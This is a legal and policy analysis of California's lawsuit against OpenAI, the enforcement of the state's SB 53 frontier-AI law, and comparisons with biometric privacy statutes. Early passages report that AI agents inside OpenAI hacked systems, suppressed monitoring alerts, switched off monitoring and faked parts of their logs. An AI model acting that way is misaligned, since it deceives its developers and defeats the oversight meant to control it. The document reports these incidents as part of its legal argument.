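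OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. His objection raises a fair question about enforcement policy, but it is a weak legal defence, since a company can't normally escape liability because others broke the same law. Bonta had told Cheng in September that he was looking at Anthropic.

Pusateri's other point may help the company more. He told Boone that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Courts grant injunctions to prevent future misconduct, so OpenAI could argue that none is needed because it has already fixed the problem, though this would not protect it from penalties for past misconduct. But the state notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to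 suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

Bonta wrote in his newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December.

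### The other states' suits

Many other states were already suing OpenAI when Bonta filed, mostly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General sued on 1 June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices act and common law. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance, against five OpenAI companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Texas also sued, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Boone, states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Vinyas notes that most of these suits use the hacking incidents mainly to show that OpenAI hid risks from its customers, while California treats the owners of the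 attacked systems and the public as the victims. Some of the other states also ask for more specific orders, such as mandatory disclosure of incidents or a halt to developing new models until outside experts have verified the safeguards. All of these states rely on general law, as California does, although only California had a framework law to use.

### Why the state left out SB 53

The complaint's caption names the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code. Vinyas's list of claims includes none for violating SB 53, either directly or through the UCL, and the news accounts by Xinhua, Boone, Johnson and Barmann report none. These accounts may have left out a mention of SB 53 in the factual background, but it is unlikely that they all left out a claim. Bonta does not appear to have publicly explained the lack of an SB 53 claim, so any account of his motives is an inference, even if it rests on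 well-documented facts.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers must involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators amended the bill to confine some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if the governor had signed it.

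The state's view is open to question. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their logs. The act excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that a raid on five datasets does not show that.

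Even if the state is right, its view explains only why Bonta did not accuse OpenAI of failing to report an incident. A developer can violate its framework without having a reportable incident. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, so it could well include a promise about containing them.

OpenAI's own lobbying suggests a wider gap in the law. In August, the company asked California to require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI presumably thought SB 53 did not already require this. A developer could still have this duty if it had promised such monitoring in its framework.

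Remedies may have mattered too, though that is an inference. SB 53 does not provide for injunctions, and the state's first request is for OpenAI to change how it works. The UCL also makes a preliminary injunction easier to get. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body is likely to win and the law it is enforcing specifically provides for injunctions, courts presume that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

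Deception was probably also easier to plead, though this too is an inference. The table compares the state's deception claim with the two closest claims under SB 53.

| | Deception under the UCL | False statement under SB 53 | Breach of framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The statement was likely to deceive the public | The statement was materially false or misleading, and concerned catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | The developer departed from its published framework |
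| Effect of an honest mistake | No defence | Excused if the statement was reasonable | No exception in the text |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Injunction | Yes | None in the act | None in the act |

To prove a false statement under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. The UCL has no such requirement. Proving a breach of the framework seems simpler, but the state would need a specific promise and evidence of what OpenAI did instead. If OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, Bonta may not have had that evidence in November. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had already shown how easily OpenAI could contest the meaning of its own wording.

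Higher penalties are the least convincing explanation for suing under the UCL rather than SB 53. UCL penalties can exceed SB 53's if a court counts each person who received a misleading assurance as a separate violation. But if it counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the two defendants together would owe at most about $400,000. Each would need 200 violations for their combined penalties to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

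These advantages explain why Bonta used the UCL, but they don't explain why he left out SB 53. He could have pleaded both, and he could have borrowed a framework breach to support the injunction he wanted. The most likely explanation is that he did not yet have a framework claim he trusted. A weak claim could have given OpenAI an early victory and every other developer a ruling to cite.

Bonta can still add an SB 53 penalty claim over the July attack. A plaintiff in California can amend a complaint once without permission before a defendant responds, and judges usually allow later amendments too. If the one-year limit applies, the time to add the claim runs out in July 2027, though a later amendment could still count as on time if it rested on the same general facts as the original complaint. Documents that OpenAI must hand over in the meantime could supply the missing evidence. No public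 account indicates that Bonta plans to add the claim.

### What a ruling could settle

If the case goes to trial, a judge will decide the UCL claims without a jury, as the California Supreme Court held for such suits in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). Either side can then ask the judge for a written explanation of the decision. The judge could use it to address whether a developer's statements about its private experiments can deceive the public, how specific those statements must be, and whether a company that describes its safeguards as strong has to disclose their failures.

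Other developers would read such a ruling closely, because their frameworks and safety reports contain many similar assurances. But the ruling would not settle what it means to comply with a framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to check its sandbox every week, but checks it every two weeks. If its public statements mention only "regular" checks, the UCL's ban on deception may not cover the lapse, although SB 53, read literally, does. A judge could decide a deception claim without deciding whether such a small departure violates SB 53, or whose interpretation prevails when the promise is ambiguous.

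A developer could also comply fully with a framework that includes no commitment to a secure test environment and still lose on unfairness or nuisance claims. If the state wins on those grounds, developers will have to meet a minimum standard of care that they cannot lower by committing to less in their frameworks. But if it wins only on deception, and only over OpenAI's more specific statements, other developers' lawyers will have another reason to keep their clients' frameworks vague.

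## Why exclusive enforcement produces few court rulings

SB 53 does not define compliance with a framework, which leaves the definition to judges. They can provide one only if somebody sues, and only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalty.

### From a broken promise to a binding rule

Take the developer that promised weekly sandbox checks but made them every two weeks. California's courts would settle whether such a lapse violates SB 53 only after five steps:

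1. The attorney general sues over the lapse.
2. The developer disputes what the promise or the act means, and not just what happened.
3. A judge decides that question before the two sides settle.
4. The loser appeals.
5. The Court of Appeal decides the same question and publishes its opinion.

If the process stops after the third step, the trial judge's ruling binds the parties but no other court. In *Auto Equity Sales v. Superior Court* (1962), the California Supreme Court held that trial courts throughout the state must follow the Court of Appeal's decisions. However, the Court of Appeal leaves roughly nine in ten of its opinions unpublished, and lawyers generally may not cite those as authority. The first opinion on the framework duty would probably qualify for publication, because the court rules favour publishing opinions that establish a new rule of law.

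The last two steps are easier in New York. A trial judge's ruling there does not bind other judges either, but a party can immediately appeal most pretrial orders, including a refusal to dismiss the case. In California, the developer would have to wait for a final judgment or persuade the Court of Appeal to review the order early. New York's intermediate appeals court, the Appellate Division, also routinely publishes its decisions. It has four departments, and in *Mountain View Coach Lines v. Storms* (1984) one of them held that trial judges must follow another department's ruling until their own department or the state's highest court decides otherwise. A single early appeal could therefore produce an interpretation of the RAISE Act that trial judges across the state must follow, at least for a while.

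Enforcement cases in California can take years to produce an appellate opinion. The state sued Johnson & Johnson over its mesh implants in 2016, and the Court of Appeal published its opinion in 2022. The Overstock case lasted from 2010 to 2017.

Even a published opinion may settle less than developers would like. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, describe a single ruling as creating only the narrowest rule needed to explain its result, with broader rules emerging from a series of decisions on slightly different facts. If a court held that a developer broke a promise of weekly checks by checking every two weeks, developers would still not know whether checking on the eighth day also breaks that promise. Landes and Posner also treat precedents as capital that loses value as conditions change. In their sample of 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975, half of the citations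 to courts other than the US Supreme Court were less than 4.3 years old. Rulings on frameworks may lose value even faster, because a developer can rewrite the sentence that the court interpreted.

### An estimate from invented numbers

Perhaps a dozen companies in the world count as large frontier developers, so there are few possible defendants. Only one office in each state can sue them for the penalty. That office will probably sue over few of the breaches it hears about, since it has a small staff and much other work. The record under older privacy laws also suggests that public enforcers settle most of their cases. If all this is right, few cases under the framework laws will reach a decision, and even fewer will reach an appeal.

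The statutes guarantee only that one office may seek the penalty. The rest is prediction, and nobody yet has data on framework cases, so the inputs below are invented. Suppose 30 breaches become known in California over ten years. The attorney general sues over one in ten. Judges decide one in ten of those suits, and half of the decisions lead to a published appellate opinion. The expected number of opinions in a decade is

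30 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15

or one about every 67 years. The figure of 30 breaches is not extravagant, since the Midas Project alleged violations over four OpenAI releases in SB 53's first year alone. The other inputs have less behind them.

The table changes one input at a time and then adds private plaintiffs. That last scenario assumes that courts adopt the penalty-only reading and let private plaintiffs base their own claims on a breach of SB 53. It also assumes that they sue over one breach in five, that judges decide a fifth of those suits, and that half of the decisions lead to published opinions. This adds 0.6 published opinions a decade. The last column treats each breach as independent of the others.

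| Change to the inputs | Opinions per decade | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 14% |
| 90 known breaches instead of 30 | 0.45 | 36% |
| The state sues over every breach | 1.5 | 79% |
| Judges decide every suit | 1.5 | 79% |
| Every decision leads to a published opinion | 0.3 | 26% |
| Private plaintiffs also sue | 0.75 | 53% |
| Private plaintiffs also sue, but half of their opinions concern only their right to sue | 0.45 | 36% |

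More appeals would make the least difference, because in the model, half of all decisions already produce an opinion. The state's willingness to sue and to refuse a settlement matters much more. An attorney general who sued over one breach in five and took a quarter of those suits to a decision would produce 0.75 opinions a decade without any private lawsuits. Exclusive enforcement therefore makes the number of rulings depend on one office's habits, but does not by itself make rulings rare.

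The last row is probably the more realistic estimate for private plaintiffs, at least in the early years. Many of their appeals would concern whether they had lost money, or whether they could borrow SB 53 at all, so the court might never rule on the framework.

These figures are long-run averages, and the first decade would produce fewer opinions. If an opinion arrives six years after the breach, only breaches from the first four years can produce one within the decade, which lowers the 0.15 figure to 0.06. Adding New York and Illinois could roughly triple the total, but a New York opinion does not bind a California judge, and the three offices might well act together over the same breach.

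### Which cases reach a judge

The assumption that judges decide one suit in ten is easy to dispute. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1982) presents an economic theory of what determines that share, in which the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes.

Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* explains the model, in which each dispute is a point on a line showing how far the defendant fell short of the legal standard. Both sides know where the standard lies but can only estimate the position of their own case. If the state thinks the case sits exactly on the standard, it gives itself a 50% chance of winning. A developer whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to itself puts the state's chance at 16%. With a disagreement of 34 percentage points, they may find no settlement that both prefer to a trial. If the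 state instead places the case two standard deviations on the developer's side of the legal standard, and the developer's estimate is again one standard deviation more favourable to itself, they disagree by only about two points and settle. Close cases therefore go to trial more often than clear ones.

In simplified form, the parties go to trial when

*s* − *d* > *C* / *J*

where *s* is the state's estimate of its chance of winning, *d* is the developer's estimate of the state's chance, *C* is how much more a trial would cost the two sides together than a settlement, and *J* is the amount at stake. Suppose *C* is $3 million. For a single violation of SB 53, *J* is at most $1 million, so the right-hand side is at least 3. The left-hand side can never exceed 1, so the case always settles. If the state could plausibly claim 40 violations, *J* would be $40 million, and any disagreement above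 7.5 percentage points would lead to a trial. The low cap that weakens SB 53 as a deterrent may therefore also reduce the number of rulings on it.

Real parties care about more than the penalty, because a ruling could affect the developer's later releases and the state's later cases. If both sides valued those effects equally, *J* would rise and more cases would go to trial. If the developer had more to lose than the state had to gain, the model predicts that the state would win fewer than half of the cases that reached trial, and Klerman and Lee report partial support for this prediction. Marc Galanter described a related tactic in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), in which a party that expects to face the same issue repeatedly settles the cases likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fights the others. Either a developer or an attorney general could do this.

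The model also assumes that everyone knows the legal standard, but nobody does under a new statute. That uncertainty gives the two sides more to disagree about, so judges may decide more than one in ten of the early suits.

Neither side, however, takes full account of a ruling's value to everyone else. A published opinion is a public good because every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing towards the case. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, made a similar complaint in terms of justice. He argued that a judge's job is to interpret statutes and give force to the values in them, but that courts can do this only when others bring them cases, and a settlement removes that opportunity. Fiss also worried that the poorer side often settles because it cannot afford to continue. California's attorney general is not poor in the way he had in mind, but an office with about eight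 posts for SB 53 may feel similar pressure when it sues a company with billions in revenue.

An attorney general represents the public and could treat a ruling's value to others as a reason to keep litigating. But the attorney general who commits resources to a long case may leave office before the court rules. Three attorneys general held office during the mesh litigation. In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff respond to Fiss by arguing that he relies perhaps too heavily on courts to articulate society's values. They have a point when a model is already dangerous, because a settlement can change the developer's conduct years before an appeal would.

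### What private plaintiffs would bring

Private parties bring most enforcement litigation in the United States. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, reported more than 1.6 million suits to enforce federal laws over the preceding decade, about 97% of them litigated privately. A law with a dozen possible defendants would never attract that many suits, but a legislature that lets only one public office sue gives up the usual source of cases. It also gets little explanation when that office decides not to sue. According to *In Praise of Private Antitrust Litigation* (2019), American antitrust agencies spend enormous amounts of time deciding not to proceed with cases, without judicial review and with little public explanation.

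*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) makes the classic economic argument against private enforcers. A legislature can save money on investigators and courts by deterring violations with a high fine and a low chance of punishment. But a high fine gives private enforcers who keep it a reason to pursue more violators. This raises the chance of punishment above the level the legislature wanted, and society spends too much on enforcement.

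Landes and Posner add that almost every rule, read literally, prohibits some conduct its drafters did not mean to prohibit. The framework duty looks like a good example. A public enforcer with a monopoly can ignore harmless violations, while private enforcers will sue whenever they expect a profit.

The worry about high fines hardly applies to private claims under the UCL, which offer neither penalties nor damages, though legal fees may tempt some lawyers to sue. The point about literal reading is harder to dismiss, but courts can also decline to apply a rule to absurd cases, as Landes and Posner accept. They also recognise that a public monopoly on enforcement is dangerous because officials can punish political opponents or spare a favoured competitor.

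*Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) cautions against assuming that private enforcement is strong and public enforcement weak. An agency with money, legal powers and determined leaders can achieve more than private plaintiffs with little to gain. Legislatures can also combine the two, for example by having an agency write rules that private parties then enforce. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Stephenson, 2005) argued for giving agencies more say in when private suits should be available. Neither California nor New York combined public and private enforcement for its framework duty.

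Private plaintiffs could also create bad law. Suppose a user with a $20 subscription sues over a late safety test, and the Court of Appeal rejects her weak case by holding that only departures causing actual harm violate SB 53. That holding would bind the attorney general in every later case, including those over dangerous lapses that caused no harm. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025), a survey of recent scholarship, notes warnings that heavy reliance on private litigation can produce inconsistency and excessive deterrence. Districts of the California Court of Appeal can reach conflicting conclusions, and a trial judge may then choose between them.

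*Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* says that public enforcement makes policy more coherent and politically accountable, but that private enforcement protects against capture by political or interest groups. Section 17209 of California's UCL provides some protection against incoherence by requiring anyone who files an appellate brief on the law's meaning to send a copy to the attorney general, who can then ask to be heard. This allows the court to consider the state's view before ruling, though it doesn't prevent a bad ruling.

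The effect on drafting is a harder problem for supporters of private suits, because a developer that fears these suits can remove precise promises from its framework at the next annual review. Businesses have been similarly defensive under Proposition 65, California's law on warnings about toxic chemicals, which lets private plaintiffs sue for penalties if the attorney general has not acted within 60 days of their notice. Many businesses now post warnings whether or not they need them. Developers are also tempted to remove precise promises under exclusive enforcement, but they may trust one office to ignore small lapses more than they would trust every possible plaintiff.

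Case law could eventually reduce that fear. For example, a ruling that trivial departures from a framework are not violations would make precise promises safer to write. But developers would still have to draft their frameworks during the years before such a ruling, when private lawsuits could raise costs for whichever company had promised the most.

### Rulings before trial and test cases

The numerical model counts only published appellate opinions, but lawyers also learn from other sources, such as trial court rulings. A developer sued under SB 53 would probably begin with a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss the case because the alleged facts, even if true, break no law. Within months of the complaint, the judge might have to decide whether the framework duty covers trivial departures. If half of the state's suits led to a reasoned ruling like this, California would get 30 × 0.1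 × 0.5 = 1.5 of them a decade, ten times the number of published opinions. These rulings would not bind other courts, but every developer's lawyers would read them.

Early rulings can also reach the appellate courts. In *Stop Youth Addiction*, *Korea Supply* and *Rose*, the plaintiffs appealed after trial judges dismissed their claims before trial. In *Kwikset*, *Zhang* and *Abbott*, a party asked a higher court to correct the trial court in the middle of the case. Much of California's law on the UCL therefore comes from disputes in which neither side had yet proved its case. Private plaintiffs brought five of these six cases, which supports the view that private suits generate precedent, though the six are not a random sample.

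The state would have only partial control over early appeals. If a judge dismisses an SB 53 claim, the attorney general can appeal. If the judge lets it proceed, the developer can only petition the Court of Appeal to intervene, and that court denies most of these petitions without a published opinion. Early appellate opinions would therefore tend to come from cases the state had lost in the trial court.

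An attorney general who wanted a ruling could bring a test case. The allegation that OpenAI published no risk tiers for three models would be a good candidate, because the parties would have few facts to dispute and would have to argue about the law. A single opinion could decide for all developers whether a harmless departure from a framework is a violation, whether an honest misreading is an excuse, and how to count violations.

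This is a good reply to the argument from rarity, because one opinion of that kind would be more useful than several on narrow points. But every developer writes its own framework, so a ruling on what OpenAI's promise means would do little to clarify a differently worded promise by Google. In their paper on precedent, Landes and Posner doubted that many decisions are clear enough to prevent later disputes altogether. A highly specific ruling controls few other cases. If the ruling is general, developers can still argue about how it applies to them. For example, if the Court of Appeal held that only "material" departures violate SB 53, the next developer would argue that its own departure was immaterial.

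### When developers sue the state

Developers can still sue the attorney general under exclusive enforcement. xAI did so in December 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The company argued that its datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In January 2026 it asked the federal court to suspend enforcement, arguing partly that the law was too vague (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026).

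xAI did not have to wait for the state to sue. The judge found a credible threat of enforcement because California had declined to rule out an action against the company, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. A developer could use the same reasoning to challenge SB 53.

Getting into court did not win xAI the order it wanted. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

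A similar challenge to SB 53 could decide whether the state may compel a developer to publish a framework. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a more relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow it would have little left to apply to. A ruling that upheld the duty to publish would not clarify what compliance requires.

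A vagueness claim could bring a judge closer to that question. The Fourteenth Amendment requires a law to give people fair notice of what it prohibits, and a judge can sometimes save an unclear law by reading it narrowly. But a developer would have to explain why SB 53's framework duty is too vague to understand when the developer wrote the framework itself. A federal judge's reading also would not bind California's courts. The Ninth Circuit can ask the California Supreme Court to interpret a state law, but the state court may decline.

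A developer that wanted a ruling on its own framework could ask a California court to declare that its planned conduct complies. But the developer would need a real and present dispute with the attorney general, and a company that has heard nothing from that office has little reason to start one.

### Rules from New York's financial regulator

New York can clarify its law without waiting for a lawsuit. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue regulations to implement the RAISE Act, possibly including further reporting and publication requirements (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). For instance, it could require a developer to disclose every departure from its framework within a set time. The rule would apply to all large developers covered by the act, while a court ruling starts from one company's past conduct. If developers use the same framework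 in every state, readers in California would benefit too.

The office's authority to define "comply" is less certain. The act expressly mentions regulations on reporting and publication, and a developer could argue that the office cannot go further. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because a state health council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A regulation treating a promised test as late once its stated deadline passed would probably survive such a challenge, but one prescribing which tests every developer must run probably would not, because the legislature left that choice to developers.

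New York's courts also decide pure questions of statutory meaning for themselves, but give more weight to an agency's view where technical expertise matters. A challenge to a regulation could therefore lead a court to interpret provisions that courts had not interpreted because there were too few enforcement suits.

Even with a valid regulation, the attorney general would still have to sue, and a judge would have to decide whether a particular developer had broken its promise. Landes and Posner observed that letting an agency interpret a law before anyone can enforce it moves discretion from one public body to another. New York's ordinary rulemaking procedure would at least make the agency's interpretation public, because it requires an agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

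The office can also accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of some of the act's reporting duties, but not in place of the duty to follow a framework. From January 2028, it must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised incident information, and it can recommend changes to the act in that report.

### California's yearly reviews

California gave no agency a comparable power over frameworks. Ziosi and her colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53, but no state office can set that level by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about when a federal reporting scheme may replace the state's own incident reports.

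SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider technological developments and recommend whether the Legislature should change these definitions. If the Legislature lowered the revenue threshold, more companies would have a framework duty and the number of possible cases would grow. The review does not cover the meaning of "comply". The department could point out that the word is causing problems, but only the Legislature could amend the act to define it.

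## What biometric and privacy laws show

The estimate of one published opinion every 67 years uses invented inputs. Older privacy statutes can supply some real inputs, because several states regulate similar conduct but differ in who can sue. Illinois, Texas and Washington all restrict how companies collect biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face or iris. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while Texas and Washington leave enforcement to the attorney general. California's general privacy act allows both private suits and attorney general enforcement, for different kinds of violation.

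### Private suits in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act took effect in October 2008. Before a company collects a person's fingerprint, it must tell them in writing why it wants the print and how long it will keep it, and get their written release. Under section 20, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, any person "aggrieved" by a violation may sue. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. They can also recover legal fees and ask for an injunction.

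For years, hardly anyone sued. In *DMCAR Trend #4*, Maatman and Riley count about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016. Both are lawyers at Duane Morris, which defends companies against class actions. Legal Newsline reported fewer than 60 suits in 2017 and more than 300 in every year from 2019 to 2024.

The jump in 2019 coincided with *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019). In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach had to scan his thumb to get his season pass at an amusement park, and he told his mother there was no paperwork. She sued on his behalf, and the park argued that she could not because the scan had done him no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of the act is enough by itself to sue, partly because the legislature had provided no other way to enforce the act, so private suits needed "substantial force".

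Two more rulings in February 2023 increased companies' potential liability. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, the defendant argued for the one-year time limit that Illinois applies to invasions of privacy, but the court allowed five years for every claim under the relevant section, as Proskauer explains. Like the Illinois biometric law, SB 53 sets no time limit, and California's attorney general probably has only one year to seek its penalty.

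In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), a restaurant manager had scanned her finger for years to see her pay stubs and use a computer. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because it had collected her fingerprint only at the first scan. The court held, four to three, that the company collected the print again with every scan and disclosed it again each time it sent a scan to its outside vendor. The dissenters thought she could lose control of the same fingerprint only once. White Castle estimated that the majority's reading could cost it more than $17 billion for 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. The majority replied that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature clarify its intentions about damages.

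The legislature did so in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can recover once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. With 9,500 employees and one vendor, each employee could recover at most twice, once for collection and once for disclosure. The maximum would be $19 million if the company was negligent and $95 million if it was reckless. The amendment also accepts an electronic signature as a written release.

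Maatman and Riley count 362 suits in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, about 65% fewer than the year before. They think plaintiffs' lawyers moved to statutes that paid better. Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), however, mentions "increased filings", so the size of the drop may depend on who is counting. Settlements also fell, from about $207 million in 2024 to $136.6 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *DMCAR Trend #1*, though those totals may include only the largest ones.

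In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, held that the amendment also applies to cases that were pending when it passed (Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026)). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expected this to lower settlements further. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

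### What the Illinois rulings were about

Nobody keeps an official count of suits under the act. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023) cites a Reuters figure of nearly 2,000 between 2017 and February 2023. Adding Maatman and Riley's later numbers brings the total to roughly 2,900 by the end of 2025.

Those suits have produced seven decisions by the Illinois Supreme Court, about one for every 400 suits. Only two are mainly about what companies must do. *Cothron* interpreted "collect" and "disclose", and *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023) decided how far the act's health care exemption extends to hospital workers. The others concerned who can sue and how long they have to do so, whether an insurer must pay for a company's defence, and whether workers' compensation law or federal labour law bars a claim.

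The earlier estimate for private suits under SB 53 may therefore be too high. It assumed that half of the opinions in those suits would concern only the plaintiffs' right to sue. If the share that interprets the duty is instead two in seven, as in Illinois, private suits would bring California's total to about 0.32 useful opinions a decade, not 0.45. But seven decisions are a small sample, and the Illinois Supreme Court tends to take the questions that affect the most cases, which at first were about access to court.

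Lower courts have decided more of the detailed questions, such as whether a company possesses users' data and whether an exemption applies. In 2026, the Seventh Circuit agreed that Samsung's users had not plausibly alleged that the company possessed their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). The same year, it revived a case against an eyewear company because a judge needed more evidence to decide whether a "virtual try-on" tool fell under the health care exemption (Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*). Truck drivers are also going ahead with a class action against the Union Pacific railway, despite its attempt to rely on an exemption for state contractors (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*).

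Hardly any of this case law came from trials. *Rosenbach*, *Tims* and *Cothron* all reached the Illinois Supreme Court through procedures that let a lower court send up a legal question mid-case. The first jury trial under the act was in October 2022, 14 years after it took effect. The jury found that BNSF, a railway, had violated the act 45,600 times, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, a tiny fraction of the damages it had estimated it could owe.

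### Texas's long silence and two large settlements

A Texas company must likewise inform people and get their consent before it captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. The attorney general "may" sue for a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation (Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 503.001*). Like New York's RAISE Act, the statute does not say that only the attorney general may sue. On the page *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*, the attorney general nevertheless claims "exclusive authority" to enforce it. A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue for the penalty too, but it did not become law.

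The section has had its present number since April 2009, when the state reorganised its business code, and the legislature has amended it several times since. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the original rule to 2001. No attorney general sued under it until February 2022, almost 13 years after the renumbering and more than 20 years after the date JURIST gives.

The first defendant was Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to the Texas Attorney General, Facebook introduced a feature in 2011 that suggested whom to tag in photos, and ran facial recognition on almost every face in the photos Texans uploaded. The state said the company had never told users how the feature worked. Facebook users in Illinois had sued over the same technology in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement with them in 2021, according to ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B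 settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down, and Texas sued three months later.

Texas therefore punished a practice that private plaintiffs had already exposed and the company had already abandoned. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years, the largest settlement a single state had ever obtained. That equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, although the state's claims covered millions of people. It is about $45 per Texas resident, close to the roughly $50 per resident in Illinois. The Illinois money went to users and their lawyers, while the Texas money went to the state. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the attorney general's office would not say whether it would go into the general fund.

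Texas also sued Google in October 2022 over face and voice data collected through products such as Google Photos. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, but that sum also settled two other cases about location tracking and private browsing. The share paid for the biometric claims is not public.

Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and neither case produced an appellate ruling on what notice and consent require. Meta reached its settlement through mediation, and a trial judge in Harrison County signed it (Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay Record $1.4 Billion to End Texas Biometric Suit* (2024)). No Texas appellate court appears to have interpreted the notice and consent duty in any other case. It remains open, for example, whether a company could rely on a notice buried in its terms of service.

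The Texas Legislature answered one such question itself, without a court ruling to prompt it. Since January 2026, its *Business and Commerce Code* has barred companies from treating a person as informed and consenting merely because her picture is on the internet, unless she put it there herself. The new subsection was part of a wider law on artificial intelligence.

The Texas record suggests that enforcement by the attorney general alone can be strong. Two suits brought in $2.775 billion, about eight times as much as the Illinois settlements that Duane Morris counted for 2024 and 2025 combined. But the $25,000 penalty was a serious threat because it applied to millions of people. SB 53's cap is 40 times as high, but there would be far fewer violations to count. California's attorney general would need 1,400 violations at the maximum penalty to reach $1.4 billion, about half the Texas total.

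Two private law firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, also worked on the Meta case alongside the Texas attorney general's staff. An office with eight posts for SB 53 could in principle use outside firms too, but they are more likely to want a billion-dollar case than one worth $2 million.

### Washington's unused statute

Washington passed its biometric law in 2017 and made the attorney general its sole enforcer under the state's consumer protection act. That act currently allows penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. More than nine years after the law took effect, there is no publicly known suit or settlement under it, and no published opinion on what it requires.

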